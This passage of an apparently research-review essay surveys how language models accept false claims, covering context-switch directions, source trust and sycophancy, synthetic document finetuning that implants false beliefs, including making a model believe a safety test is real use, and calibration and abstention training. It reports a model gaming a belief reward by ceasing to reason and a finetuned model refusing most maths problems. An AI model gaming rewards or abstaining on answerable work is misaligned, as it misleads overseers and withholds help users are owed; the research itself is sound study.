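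This could mean that the models represented an answer before rejecting it. But after an incorrect answer, the late layers of the largest model gave the incorrect token about 11.5 times the probability of the correct one. Marín accepts that the models may have been favoring the token they had been given, and suggests adding random tokens as a control.

Marín also used activation patching to look for a single layer responsible for the difference. In the two models whose results Marín considered interpretable, copying activations from the correct run into the incorrect one did not consistently restore the correct answer at any layer. This is weak evidence that the process is spread over many layers, because the failure may come from how the patching was done. The two runs differ only in their last token, so copying the whole residual stream at that position should have made every later step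 match the correct run and restored the correct answer, whichever layer was patched.

None of these studies settles the order test, because they track when an answer becomes visible in a model's output or when two answers diverge. The test needs a claim whose content stays the same while the model's reason to accept it changes. Experimenters could present an invented claim, such as "The capital of Veldane is Torrick", after a note attributing it to either a reliable atlas or a known hoaxer. They could then find the earliest layer at which activations at the end of the sentence identify Torrick as the capital, and the earliest at which they predict whether the model will later rely on the claim. To rule out a probe that merely detects the word "hoaxer", they would also need sources whose reliability the model had to work out. If the content consistently appeared several layers before the signal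 that predicts reliance, that would favour a separate assent step. If both appeared together, the model might be assessing the claim as it understood it, as Richter and colleagues think people do.

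## How models accept false claims from a prompt or from training

If a prompt states that Paris is in England and then asks where Paris is, a model can answer from the prompt or from its training. The false sentence means the same thing whichever answer the model gives. Researchers can therefore keep a claim fixed, change the model's reason to rely on it, and see what changes inside the model.

### A switch between the prompt and stored knowledge

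In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) added an instruction to prompts like this one, either to ignore the context or to use only the context. They finetuned chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B to follow the instruction. For 85 to 95 per cent of questions, the finetuned models gave both the stored answer when told to ignore the context and the prompt's answer when told to use only the context.

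Minder and colleagues assumed that a model must, in some order, retrieve the answer it learned in training, retrieve the answer in the prompt, and choose which to give. To find where Llama makes this choice, they used activation patching on pairs of prompts that differed only in the instruction, copying the outputs of the attention sublayers at the last token from one run into the other. Copying the outputs of layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer in either direction, but the prompt's answer did not become probable until after layer 24. They conclude that the earlier layers record which source to use and that later layers then fetch the answer from it.

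They next looked for a single direction in the residual stream after layer 16 that carries this record. Let *h*<sub>t</sub> be the stream in the run they want to change, *h*<sub>s</sub> the stream in the run with the opposite instruction, and *u* a direction of length 1. They replaced *h*<sub>t</sub> with

*h̃* = *h*<sub>t</sub> − (*u*·*h*<sub>t</sub>)*u* + (*u*·*h*<sub>s</sub>)*u*

This swaps the part of the stream along *u* and leaves the rest unchanged. They trained only *u*, keeping the model's weights fixed, so that the swap would produce the other answer.

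Finally, they removed the instruction from the prompt and set the part along *u* by hand, to 6 for the prompt's answer or −6 for the stored one. The finetuned Llama then got 83 per cent of the question pairs right, compared with 95 per cent with the written instruction. The same direction worked in the ordinary chat version of Llama, which had not been trained on the task. That model got 73 per cent right, far more than with written instructions. Finetuning therefore seems to have used a switch the model already had.

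### Is choosing a source the same as assenting?

The switch looks a lot like a separable assent step. It takes up one dimension of one layer at one token, so both answers stay available while the model's choice between them changes. It also affects some reasoning, as in a set of questions where the prompt says that London is the capital of France and that Tunis is in the same country as London, then asks which country Tunis is in. Setting the switch worked about as well on these questions as the written instruction, or better. However, Minder and colleagues note that it generally works best when the model can copy its answer from the prompt.

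But telling a model to listen only to the context is close to telling it to suppose that the context is true. If the context says that the capital of France is London, the model can answer "London" under that supposition without endorsing the claim, so the switch may only control whether the model is supposing. Experimenters could check this by setting the switch towards the prompt for one question, then ending the intervention and asking which river runs through the French capital. If the model answered "the Seine", it would have been using the prompt's claim without endorsing it.

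This switch also differs from assent because it applies to sources rather than claims. If a prompt contained two contradictory sentences, setting the switch to "prompt" would not determine which one the model accepts. The timing, too, suggests that the switch is not assent. Someone judging whether a claim is true normally has to consider it first, but Llama settled on a source before either answer appeared at the last token. It could do so because the instruction had told it which source to use.

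Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, looked for a similar direction without giving the models any instruction. They asked questions such as "What is the capital of France?" with and without a passage stating that it is Lyon. They kept only the cases where the model answered correctly without the passage but gave the passage's answer with it. Their direction is the average activation without the passage minus the average with it, at the layer where the angle between the two averages is largest.

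Adding or subtracting this direction shifted all four models they tested, but by very different amounts. On one set of questions, pushing Gemma 2 9B towards its stored knowledge raised the share of answers matching that knowledge from 32.8 to 80.9 per cent. For the newer Qwen3 8B, that share rose only from 46.5 to 54.6 per cent, though pushing the model towards the passage raised the share of answers matching the passage from 36.7 to 56.0 per cent. Minder's method also moved Qwen3 in both directions, but by less.

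Lou and colleagues argue that their direction represents a choice between conflicting sources, not just sensitivity to context. Their controls support this only in part. They built another direction from passages irrelevant to the question, so the sources did not conflict. Depending on the dataset, this direction increased stored answers by about half to four-fifths as much as the original did. Much of the effect may therefore come from whether the prompt contains a passage at all.

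The direction also made the models slightly better at following instructions about, for example, the length and format of an answer. An instruction to write 200 words is neither true nor false, so a model can't accept it as true. This suggests that the direction partly controls how much the model uses its prompt, whatever the prompt contains. The direction also isn't very selective, because pushing Llama 3.1 8B towards its stored knowledge when there was no passage lowered its accuracy on facts it knew, from 100 per cent to between 81 and 98 per cent.

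### How much models trust a source in the prompt

Researchers can't apply these methods to the leading commercial models without access to their activations, but they can vary the source of a false claim. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) did this in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra. They took multiple-choice questions that the models answered correctly and added a sentence attributing a plausible wrong answer to the user, an unnamed third party, an expert, a reference work or a lookup tool.

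The models adopted a wrong answer far more often when it came from an apparently credible source than when it came from the user. They also adopted it more often when the source was described as having a better record of accuracy. When the user and a credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether models accept a user's false claim only to please the user. They told the models that only an independent grader would see their answers and that the score depended on accuracy alone, and they checked that the models understood who would see the answers. The false claim still influenced the models about as much as before. So at least some of what looks like deference seems to be a real change in which answer the model treats as correct.

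In a test where half the user's suggestions were right, Sonnet 5 adopted the suggestion 78 per cent of the time and Opus 5 only 21 per cent. When the suggestion came from a credible source, the rates were 98 and 27 per cent. Opus 5 was less sycophantic largely because it was less likely to change its answer at all. In open-weight models, Shapira and colleagues found that removing a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy also made the models less responsive to corrections from reliable sources. Either an assent step that handled claims from every source or a general mechanism for using the prompt would produce this pattern.

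Other models respond differently to a source's reliability. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) describes a test in which a source supported a wrong answer and the prompt stated how often that source was right. The table shows how often one model from each of four families adopted the wrong answer.

| Stated reliability of the source | 20% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
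| Gemma | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| GPT | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Gemma's increase may be reasonable, since a source that is right 90 per cent of the time is good evidence. Qwen is more worrying because it adopted the wrong answer about a quarter of the time, no matter how unreliable the source was.

*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) found that a Gemma model and a Qwen model moved towards an answer even when the prompt said that the predictor who suggested it was right 0 per cent of the time. A suggestion from such a predictor is evidence against the answer. A Spinozan could say that the models accepted the suggestion when they read it and then failed to reject it completely. But merely mentioning option D may make "D" a more likely output, much as Marín's models gave a high probability to a wrong answer they had just read.

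A source may influence a model's answer even when the model is told to ignore it. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), models were told to summarise a topic from a reliable source and ignore an unreliable one. When the reliable source was Reuters and the other was unknown, the unknown source influenced 43 per cent of Llama 3.3 70B's summaries and 24 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

A model may misjudge how reliable a source is, or judge it correctly and fail to use the judgement. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) credits this distinction to a benchmark called Learn2Discern. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) provides some evidence of the second fault. Models generally favoured the more credible of two conflicting sources, but the preferences they stated when asked differed considerably from the ones they acted on. Similarly, the participants in Pantazi's experiments may have judged a statement correctly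 when they heard it and later forgotten its label.

A model's prior knowledge also matters. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that when a model's own answer was also an option, five models followed a conflicting passage less often if the question was about a popular subject, which they had probably read about many times. Llama followed the passage 85 per cent of the time where its knowledge was weakest and 54 per cent where it was strongest. The competing-ideas account predicts this, because a false claim should have more influence when the opposing idea is weak.

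### Implanting a claim through training

Synthetic document finetuning puts a false claim into a model's weights. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used it to make models believe, for example, that people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They first wrote a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true. Another model then planned, wrote and revised about 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. Finally, they trained Llama 3.3 70B to predict the text of these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages so that the trained model wouldn't bring up cakes in unrelated conversations.

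They compared this method with two others. In one, a system prompt, which is a set of instructions placed before the conversation, tried to convince the model of the claim. The other made a targeted edit to the weights that store a fact. They measured what they call belief depth in three ways:

- **Generalization:** whether the model uses the claim in related tasks. They might ask it to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long its ovens last.
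- **Robustness:** whether it keeps the claim when someone argues against it, or when a prompt warns that its training included something false and tells it to answer from common sense.
- **Representation:** whether its activations for the claim resemble those for statements it learned in ordinary training.

The first two measures together roughly test whether a model endorses a claim. Prompted models did well on generalization but often gave up the claim under pressure. Models trained on documents did well on both, unless the claim was absurd. Targeted edits did poorly throughout.

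To test whether the trained models were only pretending to believe the claim, Slocum and colleagues told an untrained model to pretend that it was true. This model answered direct questions as though it believed the claim, but abandoned it when told to scrutinise its own reasoning. The trained models mostly kept the claim when told to do the same, so they were not pretending.

Some trained models endorsed a claim in one setting and rejected it in another. A model that had learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law used this law to solve physics problems, yet identified it as false when asked to find the errors in a text. In *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, Højmark and Scheurer (2026) report that their models could recall an implanted fact when asked about it but often failed to use it in a task where it was relevant. These models may have failed because nothing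 in the task prompted them to recall the fact, in which case the failures are little evidence of whether they accepted it.

The measure of representation gave mixed results. Ordinary truth probes scored most implanted claims as true and the original facts as false, but they did the same for claims in a prompt, which models gave up under pressure. As with the personas and long conversations discussed earlier, these probes may be detecting which answer fits the context.

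For a harder test, Slocum and colleagues then implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They trained probes to tell true statements from false ones and tested each probe on a topic excluded from its training. The probes identified most of the false facts, but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about plausible earlier events. One probe relied partly on features linked to hypothetical scenarios, so the model might have stored the less plausible claims as something like suppositions. But the synthetic documents also contained unusually many words expressing surprise, so the probe may have detected the documents' style instead.

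### Whether the source matters during training

Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents to vary the authority of the sources, and the models believed the claim about equally whether the people and institutions were real and respected, fictional but believable, or stripped of all signs of authority. A reader who accepts claims selectively should instead learn more from a document that quotes a well-known university than from one that quotes nobody. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some measures, though this changed the documents in other ways too. Belief depended much more on whether the documents agreed with each other and stated the claim clearly.

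This suggests that models don't assess each document's source before learning from it, at least when thousands of documents agree. It is weaker evidence that they can't, because none of the versions attributed the claim to a known liar or hoaxer, and no document disputed it. A person who read 40,000 articles about baking cakes at 450°F might also stop considering who wrote them.

Krasheninnikov et al. (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, found that models can learn to discount a source during training. They gave famous people meaningless aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra, and finetuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two kinds of text. The first kind was definitions stating who an alias stood for, each beginning with one of two random strings that served as source tags. The second was questions and answers that used the aliases,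 such as a question about what xyz did with the answer "Queen". Definitions with one tag always agreed with these answers, while definitions with the other never did.

In a second stage, the model was trained on new definitions, some with each tag, but no questions. It later answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent over 20 repetitions, and it was greater in larger models. The tags were random strings, so the model could only have learned their meaning in the first stage.

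The model had learned to predict the text of both kinds of definition equally well. It therefore seems to have absorbed the wording of both but relied on them to different degrees, which is roughly what the dissociation test requires. But predicting a definition's wording doesn't show that the model connected the alias with the person equally well in both cases. Krasheninnikov and colleagues consider two explanations. The model may learn less from unreliable definitions, or it may store both kinds and retrieve them selectively. Only selective retrieval would leave the content intact for something like an assent step to act on, but they think the cause may instead be the way training updates reinforce each other.

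They also included a third tag that the model had not seen before. When they asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with this new tag than on those with the reliable one. They could not explain this. If the model trusted unfamiliar sources by default and learned to distrust bad ones, that could explain why it did well with the new tag, but not why it did worse with the reliable one.

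The two studies are compatible. Krasheninnikov's model had evidence in its training data that one tag was unreliable, and discounting that tag would have helped it predict later answers. The training data for Slocum's models contained no such evidence favoring a real university over an invented one. Developers who want a model to learn less from unreliable documents may need to include other text that shows which documents are wrong.

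### Training a model to believe its prompt

*Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) combined the two routes. Researchers sometimes want a model to believe something false during a safety test, for example that the test is real use, but synthetic document finetuning needs a new training run for each set of claims. Sutradhar and Roger instead trained one model on documents about many claims, with each claim in a special "facts" tag before its document. They then put a new claim in the tag and tested whether the model would treat it as something it knew.

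One such claim was that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. A model that believed this should give a high figure when asked for the elevation of Canada's capital. Sutradhar and Roger counted a response as belief only if the model acted on the claim and never mentioned the tag or the prompt, even in its written reasoning. On simple questions about new claims, Qwen3 8B's belief rate rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 with 100 training facts and 0.86 with 10,000.

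Excluding responses that cite the prompt is reasonable, since someone who says "according to the worksheet" isn't vouching for what it says. But the rate can then rise either because the model relies on more claims or because it stops citing the prompt. In a smaller experiment, the original model acted on 30 per cent of new claims, but on only 8 per cent without citing the prompt. Scale may also matter. After this training, the larger Qwen3.6 27B acted on about 90 per cent of new claims, but on no more than 20 per cent without citing the prompt, so it mostly treated them as information it had been given.

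The beliefs were also weaker than those implanted by training on a single claim. Sutradhar and Roger had a user ask whether the model was sure and then insist that authoritative references contradicted the claim. The original model kept affirming the claim to the end in 0.6 per cent of conversations, and the trained model did so in 47 per cent. Models trained on one specific claim did so more often than either.

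### Reading falsity words with the Jacobian lens

A model might act on a claim while still registering that it is false. To check for this, Sutradhar and Roger used the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens that allows for how the remaining layers would normally change the stream. It first multiplies the stream *h*<sub>ℓ</sub> at layer ℓ by a matrix *J*<sub>ℓ</sub>, which approximates how a small change at that layer affects the last one:

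scores = Unembed(Norm(*J*<sub>ℓ</sub> *h*<sub>ℓ</sub>))

Norm is the model's final rescaling step, and Unembed turns the result into a score for every token. Sutradhar and Roger counted how many of the ten highest-scoring tokens were words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken", in English or Chinese. The table gives the average count in the middle layers just after the model has read the claim, before the user has asked anything.

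| Model | Claim in the tag | Falsity words |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Trained on one claim | That claim | 0.006 |
| Trained on one claim | A different false claim | 0.324 |
| Trained to believe the tag | True | 0.010 |
| Trained to believe the tag | False | 0.013 |

The original model registered the falsehood without being asked about it, much as Richter's readers did. This sign of falsehood almost disappeared in the model trained to believe the tag. We would expect this if the model had come to accept the claims, but it might instead have stopped checking them.

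Another test by Sutradhar and Roger gives some support to the second explanation. They put ordinary false statements in the system prompt without the tag, where the model had no particular reason to believe them. The count was 1.74 for the original model but only 0.31 to 0.34 for the trained ones, so training had made the models less likely to register falsehoods in the system prompt generally. The results were similar when they refitted the lens to each trained model, so the drop wasn't just due to a poorly fitted lens.

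The lens also reads words the model is disposed to produce. The training documents treated every claim as established and contained no hedging, so they may have taught the model not to produce words like "false" in this setting. A model could become less disposed to produce those words without starting to rely on the claim. The count also did not predict which claims the trained model would defend against push-back (correlation 0.03), although the count varied so little that a weak relationship would have been hard to detect.

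Sutradhar and Roger then added reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when it acted on the claim without mentioning the tag as its source. Its belief rate rose further and, in some tests, matched that of models trained on a single claim. It also defended claims against push-back slightly more often, in 55 per cent of conversations.

But the reward was nearly the same as the measure of belief, so the model could score well by learning not to mention the tag, whatever it believed. Earlier attempts show that this risk is real. In one, the model stopped reasoning almost entirely and achieved a perfect belief rate. A belief measure is informative only if training gives the model no incentive to satisfy it without believing the claim. Sutradhar and Roger tested the model on new kinds of questions, which helps, but the habit of not mentioning the tag can carry over to those questions. Their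 result on push-back is more useful because the reward didn't cover conversations in which a user objects.

### Acceptance in use and acceptance in training

Claims about events after a model's training data ends show most clearly that accepting a claim from a prompt differs from accepting one from training. The model has no knowledge that contradicts such a claim, so it should be easy to accept, and it was in Slocum's experiments, where models learned the claims through training. But when Sutradhar and Roger put such claims in the prompt, their models were especially likely to name the prompt as the source and to give the claim up when challenged. A model can see that a claim came from its prompt, but after training on documents it has no obvious way to tell a recent false memory from an old true one.

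Training a model on a false claim can also affect its answers about unrelated things. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real or fictional, including an invented mineral, "orrenite", and an invented river. The original model put the probability that these inventions were real at less than 1 per cent. After training on documents about a single unrelated falsehood, the average rose to 34 per cent, compared with only 6 per cent for famous fictions such as Hogwarts. Training on one false claim thus seems to have made the models more credulous, mainly about things they knew nothing about. This could be a shift in some general standard for accepting claims, or the models may have learned that confident documents about unfamiliar things are normal.

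Comparing prompts with training isn't entirely fair, because a prompt usually states a claim once or a few times, while training repeats it in thousands of documents. Slocum and colleagues narrowed this gap by putting 20 earlier exchanges in the prompt, eight of which treated the claim as true. This strengthened belief, but not to the level that training achieved. A much longer prompt might reach that level.

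Prior knowledge strongly affects how readily models accept false claims in both settings. Models resist a false passage in a prompt more when they know the subject well, and the probability a model gives to a false claim before training predicts fairly well how deeply training will implant it (*r*² near 0.6 on most of Slocum's measures). People also resist false claims better when they have relevant knowledge. This favours the competing-ideas account over one in which every claim must pass through the same assent step.

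Accepting a claim from a prompt and accepting it from training seem to differ mainly in how much the source matters and how well the claim survives a challenge. A model can often rely on a claim from a prompt provisionally and keep track of where it came from. Training on consistent documents tends to make the claim part of what the model knows, and can make the model represent the original fact as false. Such training changes the content as well as the endorsement, so it can't show that the two are separable.

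A direct comparison of prompts and training would use the same invented claims in both. Experimenters could first train a model to believe that one fictional newspaper is reliable and another is not. They could then present new claims from each newspaper, either in a prompt or in training documents, repeating them equally often. If the model discounted the unreliable newspaper's claims in prompts but not in training, the difference would lie in how it accepts claims rather than in how often it has seen them.

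## What calibration and abstention training change

Training a model on false documents can change which claims it accepts. More often, developers want to stop a model from making claims it has no good basis for, so they reward it for abstaining when it is unsure or for reporting its confidence accurately. This training could work by changing which claims the model accepts, but it can also work in simpler ways.

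Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of a medieval duchy. The model estimates that its best guess has a 60 per cent chance of being right. Its threshold for answering is 50 per cent, so it answers, and it states the town's name as plain fact. Training could change the guess, the probability estimate, the threshold, or how confidently the answer is worded.

| Target | Possible change | Sign of the change |
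|---|---|---|
| Stored knowledge | The model learns the capital | More right answers when it has to answer everything |
| Estimate of being right | The estimate falls to 20 per cent, because guesses like this are usually wrong | Better separation of right answers from wrong ones |
| Threshold for answering | The model now requires 75 per cent | More abstentions, with the same guesses and estimates |
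| Words for confidence | The model adds "probably" | Different stated confidence, with the same estimates |

Researchers can't observe a model's estimate directly, and the model's reports may be a poor guide to it. In Kumaran's experiments, verbal confidence tracked readiness to commit more closely than it tracked correctness. Good calibration doesn't show that the estimates are informative, because a model that gets 62 per cent of questions right would be well calibrated if it stated 62 per cent confidence in every answer.

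### When guessing pays

Suppose a right answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*), where *t* is between 0 and 1. If the chance of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) · *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

The expected score for answering is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*, so *t* is the threshold for answering. If *t* is 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3. If a model has a 60 per cent chance of being right, its expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain. With an 80 per cent chance, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2, so it should answer.

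Most benchmarks give no points for either a wrong answer or an abstention. With no penalty for errors, the threshold is zero, so any guess with some chance of being right has a better expected score than "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that this is a major reason why models still guess. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and even that one might score "I don't know" lower than an answer with factual errors.

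They illustrate the problem with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, the set of factual questions that Kumaran also used. They also ran GPT-5-mini with an added instruction that only right answers earned credit, so it should guess if unsure. The table gives percentages of all questions.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
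| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 |

Without the instruction, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. If each wrong answer lost one point, o4-mini would score −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini would score −5.

The instruction to guess can't have taught GPT-5-mini any facts, so the change in its behaviour is good evidence that it has a threshold for answering that a prompt can move. The model also seems to have been abstaining mostly on questions it would have got wrong. When told to guess, it answered 62 more questions in every hundred but got only about six more right. That is a success rate of about 9 per cent for the additional answers, compared with 43 per cent for the answers it gave without the instruction.

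A benchmark that counts only right answers can also discourage developers from adopting a useful safeguard. Kalai and colleagues had models answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44 to 14 per cent, but cut its right answers from 49 to 42 per cent, so the safeguard would lower the model's score on such a benchmark.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question. When the prompt explained a rule equivalent to losing one point per error, GPT-5's average score under that rule rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But with stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four leading models they tested scored below zero and would have done better by never answering. They call this overconfidence. The models may have overestimated their chances of being right, but they may also have applied the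 rule badly.

Teaching models more facts would reduce guessing too, but there will always be facts that training barely covers. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated pretrained model's error rate on facts should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear only once in its training data. If a fifth of the birthdays in the data appear once, the model should give the wrong birthday at least about a fifth of the time. This result applies before finetuning, which can teach the model to abstain instead.

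### Rewarding truthful confidence

A penalty for wrong answers only requires a model to judge whether its chance of being right is above a threshold. To train a model to report the chance itself, developers need a proper scoring rule, which is a score that is best when the report is truthful. The best-known example, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome.

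Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combined the Brier score with a reward for being right. Let *c* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let *q* be the stated confidence. The reward is

*R* = *c* − (*q* − *c*)<sup>2</sup>

If the real chance of being right is *p*, the squared error is (1 − *q*)<sup>2</sup> with probability *p* and *q*<sup>2</sup> with probability 1 − *p*. Its average is therefore (*q* − *p*)<sup>2</sup> + *p*(1 − *p*). Subtracting this from *p*, the average of *c*, gives

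expected reward = *p*<sup>2</sup> − (*q* − *p*)<sup>2</sup>

Whichever answer the model gives, it does best by reporting a confidence *q* equal to *p*, the probability that the answer is right. If *p* is 0.6, reporting 60 per cent earns 0.36 on average, while reporting 100 per cent earns 0.20. A model that reports *q* = *p* earns *p*<sup>2</sup> on average, so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

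Not every proper scoring rule has this second property. With a logarithmic score in place of the squared error, a model that truthfully reports a 25 per cent chance of being right scores about −0.31 on average. It could get 0 by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting no confidence in it. Damani and colleagues saw this happen in a toy task, predicting the next draw from an unknown distribution after seeing at most five draws. The model trained with the logarithmic score learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time, which gave it perfect calibration but zero accuracy.

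In their main experiment, they trained Qwen 2.5 7B on 20,000 questions that require facts from two different paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. The model wrote out its reasoning, gave an answer, discussed what might be wrong with it and stated a confidence between 0 and 1. For comparison, they trained another copy with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded only right answers.

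The table gives results on HotpotQA, whose questions are the same kind as those used in training, and averages over six other datasets. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across ten groups of answers, sorted by stated confidence. AUROC measures how well stated confidence predicts whether an answer is correct.

| | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
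| HotpotQA, before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| HotpotQA, ordinary training | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA, calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Other datasets, before training | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Other datasets, ordinary training | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Other datasets, calibration reward | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The calibration reward hardly affected accuracy on HotpotQA, so the calibration gain there didn't come from extra knowledge. The model also didn't just learn to state the same lower confidence every time, since that would have produced an AUROC of 0.5.

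It is harder to tell whether the calibration reward improved the model's estimates or only its reports of them. The model with ordinary training gave near-certain confidence for almost every answer, but on HotpotQA the probabilities of its answer tokens separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.72. The stated confidence of the model trained with the reward scored slightly lower, at 0.69. So the reward may mainly have taught the model to report information about which answers are right that a model has even without it. On the other datasets, token probabilities scored only 0.60, compared with 0.68 for stated confidence. Better estimates could explain that difference, but so could better reporting of information the model already had.

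Writing about uncertainty explains only part of the gain in calibration. When Damani and colleagues told the calibrated model to skip its discussion of what might be wrong, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the ordinary model for the same discussion lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

The reported confidences were sometimes incoherent. If only one answer can be right, the confidences a model gives to different answers should add up to no more than 1. The calibrated model's totals were close to 1 on HotpotQA but often higher on other datasets. On SimpleQA, where it got only 12 per cent of questions right, its calibration error was still 0.34. A component that consistently marked claims as accepted or rejected should do better on unfamiliar questions, but incoherent reports don't rule out such a component.

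Damani and colleagues probed only one of their models, the one with ordinary training. A linear probe on its final layer predicted correctness on HotpotQA with an AUROC of just 0.55. Without a matching probe on the calibrated model, we can't tell whether the reward changed the model's internal estimates.

A model can lose accuracy without losing knowledge. One variant trained on mathematics had a short finetuning stage before training with the calibration reward. Its accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8 per cent, compared with 50.9 per cent without the finetuning. It often found the right answer in its reasoning, then gave an apparently random number as its final answer. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to do this raised its accuracy to 49.8 per cent, so most of the drop came from how the model gave its answers.

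*RL-ARC* (2026), one successor to *Beyond Binary Rewards*, also subtracts a Brier score from the reward for a right answer, but it uses the confidence a model states in its reasoning as well as in its answer. Comparing these two confidence levels could help researchers find where a model becomes overconfident. The reward still depends on stated numbers, though, so a model could earn more of it by making better estimates or by reporting them better.

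### Rewarding abstention

*Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), describes R-Tuning, an early abstention method that finetunes a model on data that includes refusals to answer. R-Tuning's inventors argued that the ability to abstain would carry over between tasks, but later researchers found that it transferred poorly. Others found that this kind of finetuning made models decline questions they could answer.

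Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, built a version of R-Tuning to compare with their own method. They sampled 256 answers to each training question from CRAG, a factual benchmark. If none was right, they replaced the correct answer in the training data with "I don't know". They then finetuned Llama 3.1 8B on this data. The finetuned model abstained on 91.3 per cent of school mathematics problems and got 2.4 per cent right, whereas the original model got 83.0 per cent right. Learning to say "I don't know" about obscure facts is very unlikely to have removed the model's ability to do arithmetic, so it had probably learned to say this in response to most questions, which is a crude change in the threshold.

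On CRAG, finetuning on the correct answers alone raised the share of wrong answers from 44.5 to 71.1 per cent and lowered the share of right ones from 40.1 to 28.9 per cent. Wei and colleagues suggest that training a model to state facts it doesn't know teaches it to answer beyond what it knows.

Their own method gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which sets the threshold at 50 per cent. The training algorithm samples several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the abstentions score higher and become more likely. If it also contains right answers, those become more likely instead. If the reward treated abstentions as errors, every response in a group of wrong answers and abstentions would get the same score, and the model would learn nothing from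 that group.

After this training, Llama's wrong answers on CRAG fell from 44.5 to 16.3 per cent, while its right answers fell only from 40.1 to 38.7 per cent. Almost all the new abstentions therefore replaced wrong answers. On school mathematics, the model abstained on only 2.7 per cent of problems and got 84.6 per cent right, so it had not learned to abstain on every question.

Wei and colleagues conclude that the training made the model better at recognising the limits of its knowledge. They report that it abstained 84.5 per cent of the time on a set of hard questions that almost no method answered correctly. A model that always abstained would score higher on those questions, so it is better evidence that the trained model gave only slightly fewer right answers on the whole benchmark. But the original model may already have had the information it needed to recognise those limits. Even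 before this training, taking the most common of several sampled responses made it more accurate and more likely to abstain.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining, in tests where the model could consult retrieved documents. If this reward is *a* and the probability that the answer is correct is *p*, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when *p* − (1 − *p*) is greater than *a*, so the threshold for *p* is (1 + *a*)/2.

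| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the threshold from 50 to 75 per cent removed 6.1 points of right answers and 3.6 points of wrong ones, so about 63 per cent of the withheld answers would have been right. We would expect this if the model withheld answers that had a 50 to 75 per cent chance of being right. Between thresholds of 25 and 50 per cent, only about 13 per cent of the withheld answers would have been right, so the model probably overestimated its chance of being right on those. These calculations are rough because each row comes from a separate training run. They are still good evidence that the reward moved the threshold, but the evidence that the model's estimates improved is more indirect.

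Damani and colleagues argue that rewarding abstention can't teach fine distinctions in confidence, because the model only has to learn whether its confidence is above one threshold. In their version, a wrong answer earned 0 and abstaining earned 0.5. This model had a calibration error of 0.31 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.03 for the model trained to report its confidence. The comparison favours their method, because they told the abstaining model never to abstain and asked it for a confidence score, which it had not learned to give.

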